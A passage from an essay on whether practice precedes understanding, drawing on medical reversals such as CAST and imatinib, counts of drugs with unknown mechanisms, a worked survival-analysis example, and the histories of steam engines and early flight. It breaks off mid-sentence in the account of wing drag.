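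After CAST, the European Society of Cardiology supported a new classification of 22 heart-rhythm drugs that lists how each drug affects the heart's channels, receptors and ion pumps. As with scurvy, people studied the mechanism more closely after a treatment had failed.

### How often tested treatments fail

CAST is one trial, and people retell it because the result was shocking. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of a leading medical journal to find out how common such failures are. It counted an established practice as reversed if a study found it no better than a lesser one. Of 363 studies that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it and 138 reaffirmed it.

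Several of the same researchers have since made other counts. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered more journals and included only randomised trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) looked at cancer. *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices* (Kacew, Haslam and colleagues, 2024) examined treatments that US health agencies had recommended or authorised for COVID-19.

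| Count | Coverage | Tests of practices in use | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | one general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | three general journals, mostly 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Haslam and colleagues | three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |
| Kacew and colleagues | US advice on COVID-19 | 72 | 25 (35%) |

None of these percentages is a failure rate for medicine as a whole. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody doubts, and about two-thirds of the new practices recommended for COVID-19 had no randomised trial. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that guidelines for that specialty seldom reverse their advice, but suggests this is partly because so few researchers test it. The counts also depend on judgement. Herrera-Perez and colleagues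 admit their definition of "established" may be broad, and later reviews of the evidence had confirmed only 53% of their reversals.

The counts are even weaker evidence about mechanistic reasoning, because none of them sorts practices by why doctors adopted them. Herrera-Perez and colleagues mention both biological plausibility and non-randomised data as reasons. Some reversed treatments had even passed a randomised trial. US regulators approved olaratumab for sarcomas, a group of cancers, in 2016 after a small randomised trial, but a larger trial found in 2019 that patients who received it lived no longer than those who didn't. Judging mechanistic reasoning would require comparing the failure rate of treatments chosen for their mechanism with that of other treatments, which none of these studies did.

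A list of failures can't establish a failure rate, just as a list of famous inventions can't show how often theory follows practice. This weakens a common complaint about mechanistic reasoning. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, says that such reasoning has a "pretty bad track record" and points to a list of failures compiled by the philosopher Jeremy Howick.

### Imatinib

The leukaemia drug imatinib was also chosen for its mechanism, and it worked. In 1960 researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally short chromosome in the cancerous cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Others later found that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, joining two genes. The joined gene produces an abnormal enzyme, BCR-ABL, that makes blood cells keep multiplying. In 1990 biologists put this gene into the bone marrow cells of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia. This was stronger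 evidence of a cause than anyone had for the belief that premature heartbeats caused sudden death.

Chemists at the company that became Novartis designed imatinib to block the enzyme, and the oncologist Brian Druker led the first tests in patients. In one early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took an adequate dose. A larger trial randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or the best existing drugs. After 18 months, the abnormal chromosome had become undetectable in the bone marrow of an estimated 76% of the imatinib group and 14% of the others. About 97% of the imatinib group and 92% of the others had not progressed to an advanced stage of the disease.

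The disappearance of the abnormal chromosome, like the suppression of irregular heartbeats, is only an indirect measure of what patients care about. But 83% of the patients assigned to imatinib were alive after ten years, far more than doctors had come to expect with older drugs. The trial can't show exactly how much of this survival was due to imatinib, because most of the comparison group switched to it.

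The best evidence for the mechanism came from patients who relapsed. In many of them, the enzyme had mutated so that imatinib no longer blocked it properly. Chemists then made drugs that worked against most of the mutant forms. This is what one would expect if imatinib had helped patients by blocking the enzyme.

Even so, the chemists relied partly on trial and error. They started with a compound found in a screen for drugs against a different enzyme and modified it until it suited their purpose.

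The lung cancer drugs gefitinib and erlotinib were a less clear success. They block EGFR, a protein that tells cells to grow. According to Haslam and colleagues, regulators first approved them for a broad group of patients after a small improvement in survival, but several later trials found no survival advantage. Further studies showed that the patients who benefited had particular mutations in the gene for EGFR. EGFR was a good target, but doctors were giving the drugs to many people whose cancers didn't depend on it.

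### When to trust a mechanism

Advocates of evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s, want doctors to rely on trials ahead of expert opinion and biological argument. Their rankings of evidence usually put mechanistic reasoning at or near the bottom, or leave it out. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, thinks this goes slightly too far. He defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from a treatment, through every relevant mechanism, to a result that matters to patients, such as feeling better or living longer. Describing only part of the chain does not provide evidence that the treatment works.

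Howick argues that researchers often miss relevant mechanisms, and that even the mechanisms they know can respond unexpectedly to an intervention. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. He would trust reasoning from mechanisms only if researchers know which mechanisms link the treatment to the outcome and how each behaves under intervention. They must also take into account that these mechanisms are complicated and work only with some probability.

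The reasoning behind the CAST drugs fails the first condition. Howick repeats an estimate that such drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War, where about 47,000 Americans died in combat. At CAST's death rates, the drugs would cause that many extra deaths in a year only if about 800,000 patients as vulnerable as those in the trial took them, so the claim depends heavily on how many such patients did.

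Howick's example of sound reasoning from mechanism is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Doctors knew that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and that a clearer windpipe makes breathing easier. Researchers still ran a trial, and the patients' breathing improved, but Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

The example is persuasive, but it shows how little reliance on mechanism Howick's conditions allow. Earlier clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres safely, so only the last and most obvious step rested on mechanism alone. Imatinib would have failed the first condition before its trials, since nobody knew what else it might do in the body. Researchers also can't tell from the conditions whether they have found every relevant mechanism, and they usually discover a missing one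 only when a trial goes wrong.

### Whether doctors need both kinds of evidence

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made a stronger claim for mechanisms in 2007. As Williamson restated it in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019), to establish a causal claim in medicine one normally has to show both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. Otherwise the correlation might be due to chance, bias or an unsuspected common cause.

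Williamson gives two examples from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users of mobile phones, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the agency did not consider causation established. The agency also had only limited evidence from people, at first, that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Some years later it had little more evidence from people but much stronger evidence about the mechanism, and it concluded that the acid does cause cancer.

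Howick objects that doctors have accepted many treatments without knowing the mechanism, including aspirin, general anaesthetics and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. If several large, well-run trials agree and researchers can rule out other explanations, the trials themselves show that a mechanism exists. Howick finds this circular, because the trials have already established the effect and the mechanism adds nothing to the case. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, had already argued that the thesis is ambiguous, true on some readings and false on others.

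Williamson's reply saves the thesis from these counterexamples, but it also makes the thesis much less relevant to whether practice leads to understanding. A field could satisfy the thesis for every drug it uses, knowing that *some* mechanism connects each drug to recovery, without knowing which parts of any mechanism produce the effect or how.

Smoking is a harder case for the thesis. In *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, Wilde (2024) argues that doctors had established that smoking causes lung cancer before they established a mechanism. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians already considered causation the best explanation and suggested restricting smoking in public places. The philosopher Donald Gillies would therefore require only a plausible mechanism. Wilde points out that this weaker version gives up one of the original reasons for the thesis, namely that causal claims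 in medicine are meant to explain, which requires a mechanism that actually exists. Wilde thinks recent work on the theory of knowledge offers a way to keep the strong version.

A plausible mechanism is also weak evidence that a treatment works. Hormone replacement therapy for women after menopause had one, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats and widen blood vessels, and women who took hormones had less heart disease. Then a large randomised trial in 2002 found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women taking a combination of hormones. Earlier data had shown that women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones were unlikely to have prevented that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Defenders of the thesis can fairly say that nobody had properly established the correlation, but the trial settled the matter, at least for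 women over 60. Some researchers think younger women may still benefit.

Mechanisms may be more useful as grounds for doubting a result. In a tongue-in-cheek trial from 2001, one group of patients had shorter hospital stays on average than the rest, supposedly because somebody prayed for them years after they had left hospital. Williamson says we should reject the result because no known mechanism could make prayer work backwards in time. Howick would reject it without mentioning mechanisms, because the difference was tiny, deaths did not differ significantly, and studies that measure several outcomes often find a difference in one by chance. Both objections are good, but Howick's would not apply to a large, careful trial that produced a convincing result by chance.

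The debate has since turned to bias. In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend a developed form of the thesis against the worry that a persuasive account of a mechanism makes it easier to approve bad drugs. One of their critics' examples is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved largely on mechanistic evidence and that its maker later abandoned. Jones and colleagues reply that requiring evidence of both correlation and mechanism raises the standard. They are right that it does, since aducanumab lacked good evidence that patients did better. But their reply defends requiring mechanistic evidence in addition to evidence of correlation, whereas the regulators had accepted it as a substitute.

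Fang (2026) goes further than Russo and Williamson, arguing that a mechanism is both necessary and sufficient to establish causation. Perhaps a complete and correct account of a mechanism would be sufficient, but researchers can mistakenly think they know enough about a mechanism, as many cardiologists did about the heartbeat before CAST.

### Trials as a substitute for understanding

Trials are good at exposing false theories of how a drug works, because a comparison between two groups of patients is valid even if the researchers' theory is wrong. For the same reason, medicine can advance without researchers knowing how a treatment works. The first trials of sildenafil found it ineffective for its intended use, high blood pressure, but men taking it reported erections, and the company sold it as Viagra. Cardiologists long avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure because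 the drugs weaken the heartbeat in the short term. Trials then found that patients who took them lived longer, and *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* notes that these unexpected results led to the drugs' widespread use.

This favours Nelson's view that progress can continue without understanding over Mokyr's view that it must stall. Trials also weaken one motive for finding a mechanism because, unlike Semmelweis, the inventor of an unexplained treatment can now use a trial to persuade sceptics.

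A trial can't settle how far its result extends. Benoxaprofen relieved muscle and joint pain in trials, but Wilde recounts that it proved a poor treatment for older patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn against relying on knowledge of the mechanism for this. To be sure that a mechanism works the same way in a new group of patients, researchers may have to study them so closely that little is left to extrapolate.

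Doctors still face this problem with flecainide. After CAST, guidelines warned against it for people with many kinds of heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, although the trial had included only people who had had a heart attack. Only 19% of them had had an angioplasty to reopen a blocked artery, and another 19% a bypass operation. The 2025 and 2026 reviews both argue that the warnings went well beyond the evidence. If scars and poor blood supply made the drug lethal, some patients without either might be able to take it safely, but establishing that would require new trials.

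## Counts of drugs with known and unknown mechanisms

A regulator's list of approved drugs is a fairer sample than five famous treatments, which can't show how common unexplained drugs are. The list is fairer because a drug usually gets onto it by doing well in trials, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) took the new drugs that US and European regulators approved from 2013 to 2023 and sorted them by mechanism of action. They classified the mechanism of 49 of the 583 US drugs (8.4%) and 12 of the 424 European drugs (2.8%) as "unclear".

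Most of the gap between the US and Europe comes from drugs that Lau and Seifert found on only one regulator's list. Only the US regulator had approved 185 of the drugs, and 32 of these (17%) were among the 49 US drugs with unclear mechanisms. The other 17 were among the remaining 398 drugs on the US list (about 4%). In Europe, the mechanism was unclear for one of the 42 drugs that only the European regulator had approved and for 11 of the other 382 (about 3%).

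Lau and Seifert take this as a sign that the US regulator tolerates more uncertainty. They may be right, but their count doesn't separate drugs that Europe refused from drugs whose makers never applied there. Companies often apply in the US first, and 43 of the 185 US-only approvals date from 2023, the last year of the count, so Europe may have approved some of them since. National regulators in individual European countries may have approved others.

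Lau and Seifert also give no rule for calling a mechanism "unclear." They entered a mechanism for each drug in a spreadsheet and grouped the entries into about 30 categories, but they offer the underlying data only on request. Some of the other categories aren't mechanisms. "Antibody," for instance, is a kind of molecule, and a drug could go into that category even if nobody knew why binding its target helped patients. Lau and Seifert also list ataluren, a small molecule that patients swallow, as a gene or cell therapy. The 49 is a usable rough figure, but other pharmacologists could easily have arrived at 30 or 70.

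### How the definition changes the figure

Earlier estimates were similar. One influential review estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known target, and another team could assign targets to only about 82% of drugs, leaving 18% without one. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) looked for the missing targets and found that most were already known.

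One research team started with 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database, of which 127 had no primary target on record. The team set aside 44 of these because they were diagnostics, were applied to the skin or acted on something other than a protein, and another five because their molecules were very large. For the remaining 78, a computer program searched more than 2,500 targets for ones known to bind molecules with a structure similar to the drug's. The team then searched the literature and found that, for most of the drugs, a plausible target had already been published but was missing from the database. After this search and an update by DrugBank's curators, only 13 of the 78 drugs were left without a target, about 1% of the original 1,382.

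The unexplained share dropped from 9% to 1% almost entirely because of exclusions and reading. Anyone who compared the two figures without knowing this would wrongly conclude that pharmacologists had made many discoveries in a short time.

The team also ran its own laboratory tests on seven drugs from around the world and found that three cough medicines bind the sigma-1 receptor, a protein that earlier research had linked to coughing. The results for benzquinamide, a drug against nausea, were more worrying. DrugBank listed histamine and muscarinic receptors as its targets, and pharmacologists generally accepted this, but the team could find no direct evidence for it. In the team's tests, the drug had hardly any effect on those receptors but did bind to dopamine receptors, an accepted target for treating nausea. Until then, any count would have included benzquinamide among the drugs with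 a known target, even though the listed targets were wrong.

Even the 1% figure depends on a generous standard, because Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues kept the predictions that fitted each drug's use. With 2,500 targets to choose from, it is easier to find a plausible match than a true one. They warn that "demonstrating a target does not demonstrate a mechanism of action", and that many drugs work through several targets. Metformin was among the drugs for which they found no reasonable target.

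Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, counted a molecule as a target only if the drug binds it directly and the binding is responsible for the benefit. Antipsychotics, for example, bind strongly to many receptors in the brain, but the team accepted only two of these as targets because nobody had shown that the others contribute to the treatment. Where sources conflicted, they chose the most plausible account, and where the literature was inconclusive, they assigned no target. They reported targets for 1,578 of the 1,669 drugs they compiled, leaving 91 with no reported target.

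DrugCentral, another public database, covers 4,959 drugs and links 1,905 of them to protein targets responsible for their effects, according to *Exploring DrugCentral* (Halip, Avram and colleagues, 2023). The other 3,054 do not all have unknown mechanisms. Some drugs act on something other than a protein, and the database also includes veterinary drugs and even helium.

| Count | Drugs covered | Drugs left over | Why they are left over |
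|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Seifert, US | 583 | 49 (8.4%) | mechanism "unclear", by no stated rule |
| Lau and Seifert, Europe | 424 | 12 (2.8%) | the same |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, at the start | 1,382 | 127 (9.2%) | no primary target in the database |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, at the end | about 1,400 | 13 (about 1%) | no sensible target in the database or literature, after exclusions |
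| Santos and colleagues | 1,669 | 91 (5.5%) | no target that the team judged responsible for the benefit |
| Halip and colleagues | 4,959 | 3,054 (62%) | no protein target on record |

A count can also have no unexplained drugs because its rules don't allow any. Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2021), in *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, classified 332 approvals of cancer drugs by mechanism. Many of these drugs block kinases, a large family of enzymes. Olivier and colleagues called those that block several kinases without a clear main target "pankinase inhibitors". That was sensible for their purpose of counting how many approvals involved a new mechanism (53 did), but it gives a drug with an uncertain target a definite label.

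The curators of ChEMBL, a third database, have to fill in a mechanism field for each drug. According to *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025), they may write "Unknown", but they may also write "Laxative" or "Antioxidant" and leave the target blank. A count of drugs with blank targets would include such a laxative, but a count of drugs marked "Unknown" would not. Trapotsi and colleagues point out that many people also use "mode of action" and "mechanism of action" interchangeably, although a drug's mode of action usually means the changes it causes in cells or tissues, while its mechanism of action includes the specific targets or pathways.

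A single drug may need two entries. Imatinib most likely treats leukaemia by blocking BCR-ABL, but it is also approved for certain gut tumours, where the relevant target is probably a different protein, KIT. A drug can therefore be well explained for one disease and unexplained for another.

None of these counts uses the strict definition of mechanistic understanding. Under that definition, the unexplained share must be higher than 1% and could be much higher.

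### Drugs found by their effects and drugs aimed at a target

A high share of drugs with known targets is also weaker evidence for the inevitability claim than it looks, because it includes drugs like imatinib, which chemists designed to block a protein they had already chosen. Such drugs can't be examples of understanding that followed practice, so the relevant drugs are those that researchers found by their effects. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues write that almost all drug discovery now begins with a target, though at least half of the drugs in use date from before that was possible.

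Two teams have tried to count first-in-class drugs, the first to work through a particular mechanism, by how they were discovered. In *How were new medicines discovered?*, Swinney and Anthony (2011) examined 259 drugs that the US regulator approved from 1999 to 2008 and judged 75 to be first in class. Of these, 28 came from what they called phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect on cells, tissues or animals without choosing a target. Only 17 were small molecules found by aiming at a target. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* recounts that this raised the question of whether the industry's move to targets had made it less productive.

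*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014), by Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann of Novartis, extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that 78 of 113 drugs were discovered by starting from a target.

| How researchers found the drug | Swinney and Anthony, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecule aimed at a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologic, such as an antibody | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
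| By its effect, without a target | 28 | 33 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the drugs. Biologics are large molecules, mostly antibodies and other proteins, and researchers usually design them for a known target. If Swinney and Anthony had counted the biologics in their sample as target-based, that group would have included 42 of the 75 drugs, already a majority. The teams also differed on which drugs were first in class, since Eder and colleagues list only 67 for the decade in which Swinney and Anthony found 75.

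The five extra years also made a difference. Eder and colleagues found that a first-in-class drug typically took 22 years to get from the first relevant publication to approval, while the tools for working on targets, such as gene cloning and fast automated screening, matured only between about 1985 and 2000. All but four of the 33 drugs found by their effects originated before 1985. So a count that stopped in 2008 largely reflected how people looked for drugs in the 1970s and 1980s.

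Eder and colleagues also objected to calling all 33 of these drugs products of phenotypic screening. Only eight met their stricter definition, which requires researchers to test a large number of compounds. Each of the other 25 was developed from a substance whose effects people already knew. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, derives from a plant chemical that had been known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Nitisinone, a treatment for a rare metabolic disease, came from a family of weedkillers.

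Neither count shows which method works better, because both teams counted only successes. If companies ran ten times as many target-based projects as other projects, a roughly equal number of drugs from each would mean that the target-based projects succeeded far less often. In his talk *How medicines were discovered*, Swinney (2025) still maintains that researchers find first-in-class medicines "without a blueprint".

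Eder and colleagues report that the mechanism was unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 drugs found without a target. Researchers therefore had some account of the mechanism for the other 24, or 73%. This is the most useful figure in either paper for judging whether explanations follow. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* gives no such figure, but it reports that researchers found the early antibiotics by checking whether bacteria grew, and usually worked out the mechanisms later, often many years after approval.

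The 73% is probably too high as an estimate for all drugs found by their effects. Eder and colleagues listed drugs that acted on a new target or pathway, which is hard to establish for a drug nobody understands, so their list favors drugs that have been explained. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 33 drugs.

Biologists studying some of these drugs learned about more than how the drugs work. Sirolimus, also called rapamycin, came out of a screen of natural extracts, and studies of it helped researchers discover a signalling pathway in cells. The protein at the centre of the pathway is called mTOR, short for "mammalian target of rapamycin". Once researchers know a target, other companies can develop drugs that act on it. Among follower drugs, which use the same mechanism as an earlier drug, Swinney and Anthony counted 83 from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic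 screening.

### Why a snapshot can't give a rate

These counts do not show that people eventually explain about three-quarters of the drugs they find by trial. Each count gives only the number of drugs that lack an explanation on a given day, and very different rates of discovery can produce the same number.

The number of unexplained drugs at a given time does not show how quickly scientists explain them, or whether they ever do. Suppose three countries each have 50 unexplained drugs. The first approves ten unexplained drugs a year, and its scientists explain each one after five years. The second approves two a year, and its scientists explain each one after 25 years. The third has approved one a year for 50 years, and its scientists have never explained any.

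Estimating the rate requires knowing when each drug was approved and when, if ever, somebody explained how it works. The following 60 drugs are hypothetical. Doctors discovered all of them by observing their effects, and nobody knew how any of them worked at approval. A historian looks them up in 2026.

| Year of approval | Drugs | Explained within 5 years | Explained in years 5–10 | Explained in years 10–20 | Unexplained in 2026 |
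|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016 | 20 | 6 | 6 | not yet known | 8 |
| 2021 | 20 | 5 | not yet known | not yet known | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 29 |

If the historian counts the 29 unexplained drugs as failures, the success rate is 31 out of 60, or 52%. That is too pessimistic, because 15 of the 29 have been in use for only five years. Leaving out all 29 makes finding a mechanism look certain and fast, because every remaining drug has an explanation and 25 of the 31 were explained within ten years.

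The better method is to treat the unexplained drugs as incomplete observations. A drug approved in 2021 has been observed for only five years, so it should count for those years and then drop out of the calculation. Medical statisticians use this approach, called the Kaplan–Meier method, for patients who are still alive at the end of a study.

All 60 drugs were under observation for their first five years, and scientists explained 15 of them in that time, leaving 75% unexplained. For years five to ten, the historian can use only the 30 drugs from 2006 and 2016 that were still unexplained after five years (16 + 14). Scientists explained ten of these, leaving two-thirds unexplained, so the estimated share of all drugs still unexplained after ten years is 75% × 2/3 = 50%. For years ten to twenty, the historian can use only the 12 drugs from 2006 that were still unexplained after ten years. Scientists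 explained six of these, so the estimated share falls to 50% × 1/2 = 25%. The historian therefore estimates that scientists explain half of such drugs within ten years and three-quarters within twenty.

This method assumes that newer drugs are as likely to be explained as older ones, which may be false. In the invented data, scientists explained 12 of the 20 drugs from 2016 within ten years but only eight of the 20 from 2006, perhaps because their instruments had improved. If so, the estimate for the second decade, which comes entirely from the older drugs, will be too low for the newer ones. The method would also mislead if researchers stopped studying drugs that had gone off the market and the historian counted those drugs as still being studied. It also assumes that an explained drug stays explained, but benzquinamide did not.

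The calculation also doesn't cover what happens after twenty years. Scientists might explain the remaining quarter of the drugs by year thirty, or never. The inevitability claim is about those drugs, and testing even the version with a fifty-year deadline would require drugs that doctors had used for fifty years.

The real counts lack the dates that this method needs. Lau and Seifert give the number of approvals in each year but not the approval years of the 49 unclear drugs, and they don't say when the others were explained. The oldest drugs in their count had been in use for about a decade, whereas aspirin took 72 years to explain. *A year in pharmacology*, a review of the US approvals of 2025, reports a steady rate of about 50 approvals a year, so any list of current drugs will include some that researchers have had little time to study. A historian could supply the missing dates by recording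 when researchers explained each drug that was found by its effects, using one standard of explanation throughout.

### Whether knowing a cause pays

Companies would have a strong reason to look for causes if knowing them made drugs more likely to succeed. The best evidence that it does comes from human genetics. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes them more or less likely to get a disease, which suggests that a drug acting on that gene's protein might also affect the disease. The disease can't have caused the variant, because people inherit their genes before they fall ill, whereas in CAST a damaged heart may have caused the premature beats.

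Eric Minikel and co-workers estimated in 2024 that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. Chen, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development*, cite that figure alongside a failure rate of about 90% for drugs in clinical development. Both figures would roughly hold if 9% of unsupported programmes and about 23% of supported ones succeeded, in which case more than three-quarters of the supported programmes would still fail.

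The ratio compares programmes that companies chose to run, and those with genetic support may differ in other ways. For example, they may more often target rare diseases caused by a single faulty gene, which could be easier to treat. Genetic support identifies something that influences the disease but doesn't explain how, so it isn't the same as a known mechanism.

Genetic evidence may not tell a company whether to block a protein or make it more active. In principle it can, since if variants that make a gene overactive raise the risk of a disease, the drug should inhibit the protein. Chen and colleagues trained a computer model to predict the right direction for 47,822 pairs of a gene and a disease for which drugs already existed. The model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better where there was more genetic evidence, but only 541 of the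 pairs, about 1%, had a genetic association that passed a strict statistical test.

The team did much better, with a score of 0.85, when they ignored the disease and predicted only whether existing drugs activate or inhibit a given protein, partly because some families of proteins are better suited to one kind of drug. These predictions help chemists decide what sort of molecule to make, but a company that has linked a gene to a particular disease may still have to find out by experiment whether to activate or inhibit the gene's protein.

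## Histories of steam engines, aircraft, weather forecasting and protein prediction

Steam engine builders knew a good deal of science long before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and most of them had not asked the question his theory answered. People who think practice normally comes before explanation usually take their examples from engineering, as LeCun did with the steam engine. The dates alone seem to support them, since Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712.

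### Steam

Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam at about atmospheric pressure. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, which left a partial vacuum under the piston, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers already knew why this would work. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli had shown with his barometer that air exerts pressure. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke had let the atmosphere push a piston down against the pull of dozens of men, and in 1690 Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which steam condensed and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Historians don't know how much of this work Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read. A Swedish engineer who knew the early engines reported that the idea of the cold jet came from an accidental leak of water into the cylinder.

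Educated people could explain the steam engine's stroke from the start, but they didn't know what heat was or how much work a given amount of it could do.

In the early 1770s John Smeaton, an engineer who had measured the performance of waterwheels, built a small steam engine for testing. He changed one thing at a time and kept tables of the results. His best engines did roughly twice as much work per bushel of coal as ordinary ones, although he had no new theory of heat.

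In the winter of 1763, James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model Newcomen engine that ran out of steam after a few strokes. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times the volume of the cylinder, mostly to reheat metal that the jet of cold water had just cooled. Watt was also surprised by how much cold water a little steam could heat, and the chemist Joseph Black explained that steam gives up a large amount of "latent" heat when it condenses. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate cold vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines, on sale from 1776, burned less than half as much coal as the usual Newcomen engine for the same work. Watt later denied that Black's theory had given him the idea, but credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment.

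Watt had found which part of the engine wasted heat and how, and he correctly predicted the effect of an untried change. This meets the strict definition of mechanistic understanding, at the level of cylinders and condensers, 59 years before Carnot's book.

Engineers kept improving the engine without a general theory. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, they turned to high-pressure steam, which Watt had opposed as dangerous. From 1811 a monthly report listed how much water each mine's engine lifted per bushel of coal, so everyone could see which designs did best. The average amount lifted per bushel roughly tripled in about thirty years. Carnot's book came out partway through this period, but hardly anyone read it.

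Carnot, a French military engineer, wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much steam engines could improve, and whether another fluid might work better than steam. He imagined an ideal engine that wastes nothing and can therefore run in reverse, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one. He argued that no engine working between the same two temperatures could be more efficient than this one, whatever fluid was used.

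The modern formula for the limit takes two steps. The engine draws heat *Q*ₕ from the boiler, gives up heat *Q*꜀ to the condenser, and turns the difference into work, so *W* = *Q*ₕ − *Q*꜀. In the ideal engine, the two amounts of heat are in proportion to the absolute temperatures, so *Q*꜀/*Q*ₕ = *T*꜀/*T*ₕ. The largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is therefore

*W*/*Q*ₕ = 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ.

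With a boiler at 400 kelvin (127 °C) and a condenser at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the limit on efficiency is 1 − 300/400, or 25%. For every 100 units of heat from the boiler, an ideal engine does 25 units of work and sends 75 to the condenser.

Suppose a rival engine could get 30 units of work from the same 100 units of heat and release only 70 to the condenser. Its 30 units of work could drive an ideal engine in reverse, which would take 90 units of heat from the condenser and deliver 120 to the boiler. Together, the two engines would move 20 units of heat from the cold side to the hot side with nothing driving them. Heat never does this by itself, so the rival engine is impossible.

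Rudolf Clausius published that version of the proof in 1850, 138 years after Newcomen's engine. Carnot's own proof reached a correct conclusion but relied partly on the false theory that heat is an indestructible fluid, which James Joule's experiments in the 1840s had undermined.

Thermodynamics is also a different kind of knowledge from Watt's. Carnot's limit, like the gas law, can be stated without describing molecules. Clausius, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann added that description with the theory of moving molecules, which they developed from the late 1850s.

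The limit did show engineers which improvements were worth pursuing. A Newcomen engine turned about 1% of the coal's heat into work, when the limit for its temperatures was nearer 20%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Replacing steam with another fluid would not raise the limit, but using hotter steam would. Raising the boiler in the example to 500 kelvin lifts the limit from 25% to 40%. Rudolf Diesel, who had studied thermodynamics in Munich, started from the theory and set out in the 1890s to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could. His original plan required enormous pressures, and compressing the air would have used up most of the engine's output. He corrected the plan by trial and error over years of testing, giving up part of it, and by 1897 had an engine that turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, far more than any steam engine of the time.

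### Flight

Popular accounts often present the Wright brothers as bicycle mechanics who tinkered until something flew. In fact, their most important work in 1901 was measurement. That summer their second glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard formula,

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *L* is the lift, *S* the area of the wing, *V* the speed of the air, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights had taken *C* from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The constant *k* allows for the density of air, and its usual value of 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour) went back to Smeaton's work on windmills. The brothers worked out from their glider that it should be about 0.0033, so the old value alone had made their predictions about 50% too high.

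To check Lilienthal's numbers, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. They tried up to 200 miniature wings and measured about 50 of them carefully. One balance, made from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades, compared the lift on each wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so the brothers needed neither *k* nor an exact wind speed. A second balance compared drag with lift.

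Lilienthal's table turned out to be roughly right, but only for wings shaped like his. The tunnel tests also showed that long, narrow wings produce much more lift for their drag than short, broad ones. The 1901 glider's wings had been 22 feet by 7, and the brothers made the next glider's 32 feet by 5. The new glider performed about as they had calculated. They then used the tunnel data to design propellers, which they treated as wings travelling in a circle, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

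The Wrights knew that long wings were better but could not say why. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, published the explanation in 1918. The air under a wing is at higher pressure than the air above it, so some of it curls upwards around the tips and trails behind as two whirlpools. These push down the air flowing over the wing, which tilts the lift slightly backwards, and the backward part acts as drag. In the best case, the added drag is

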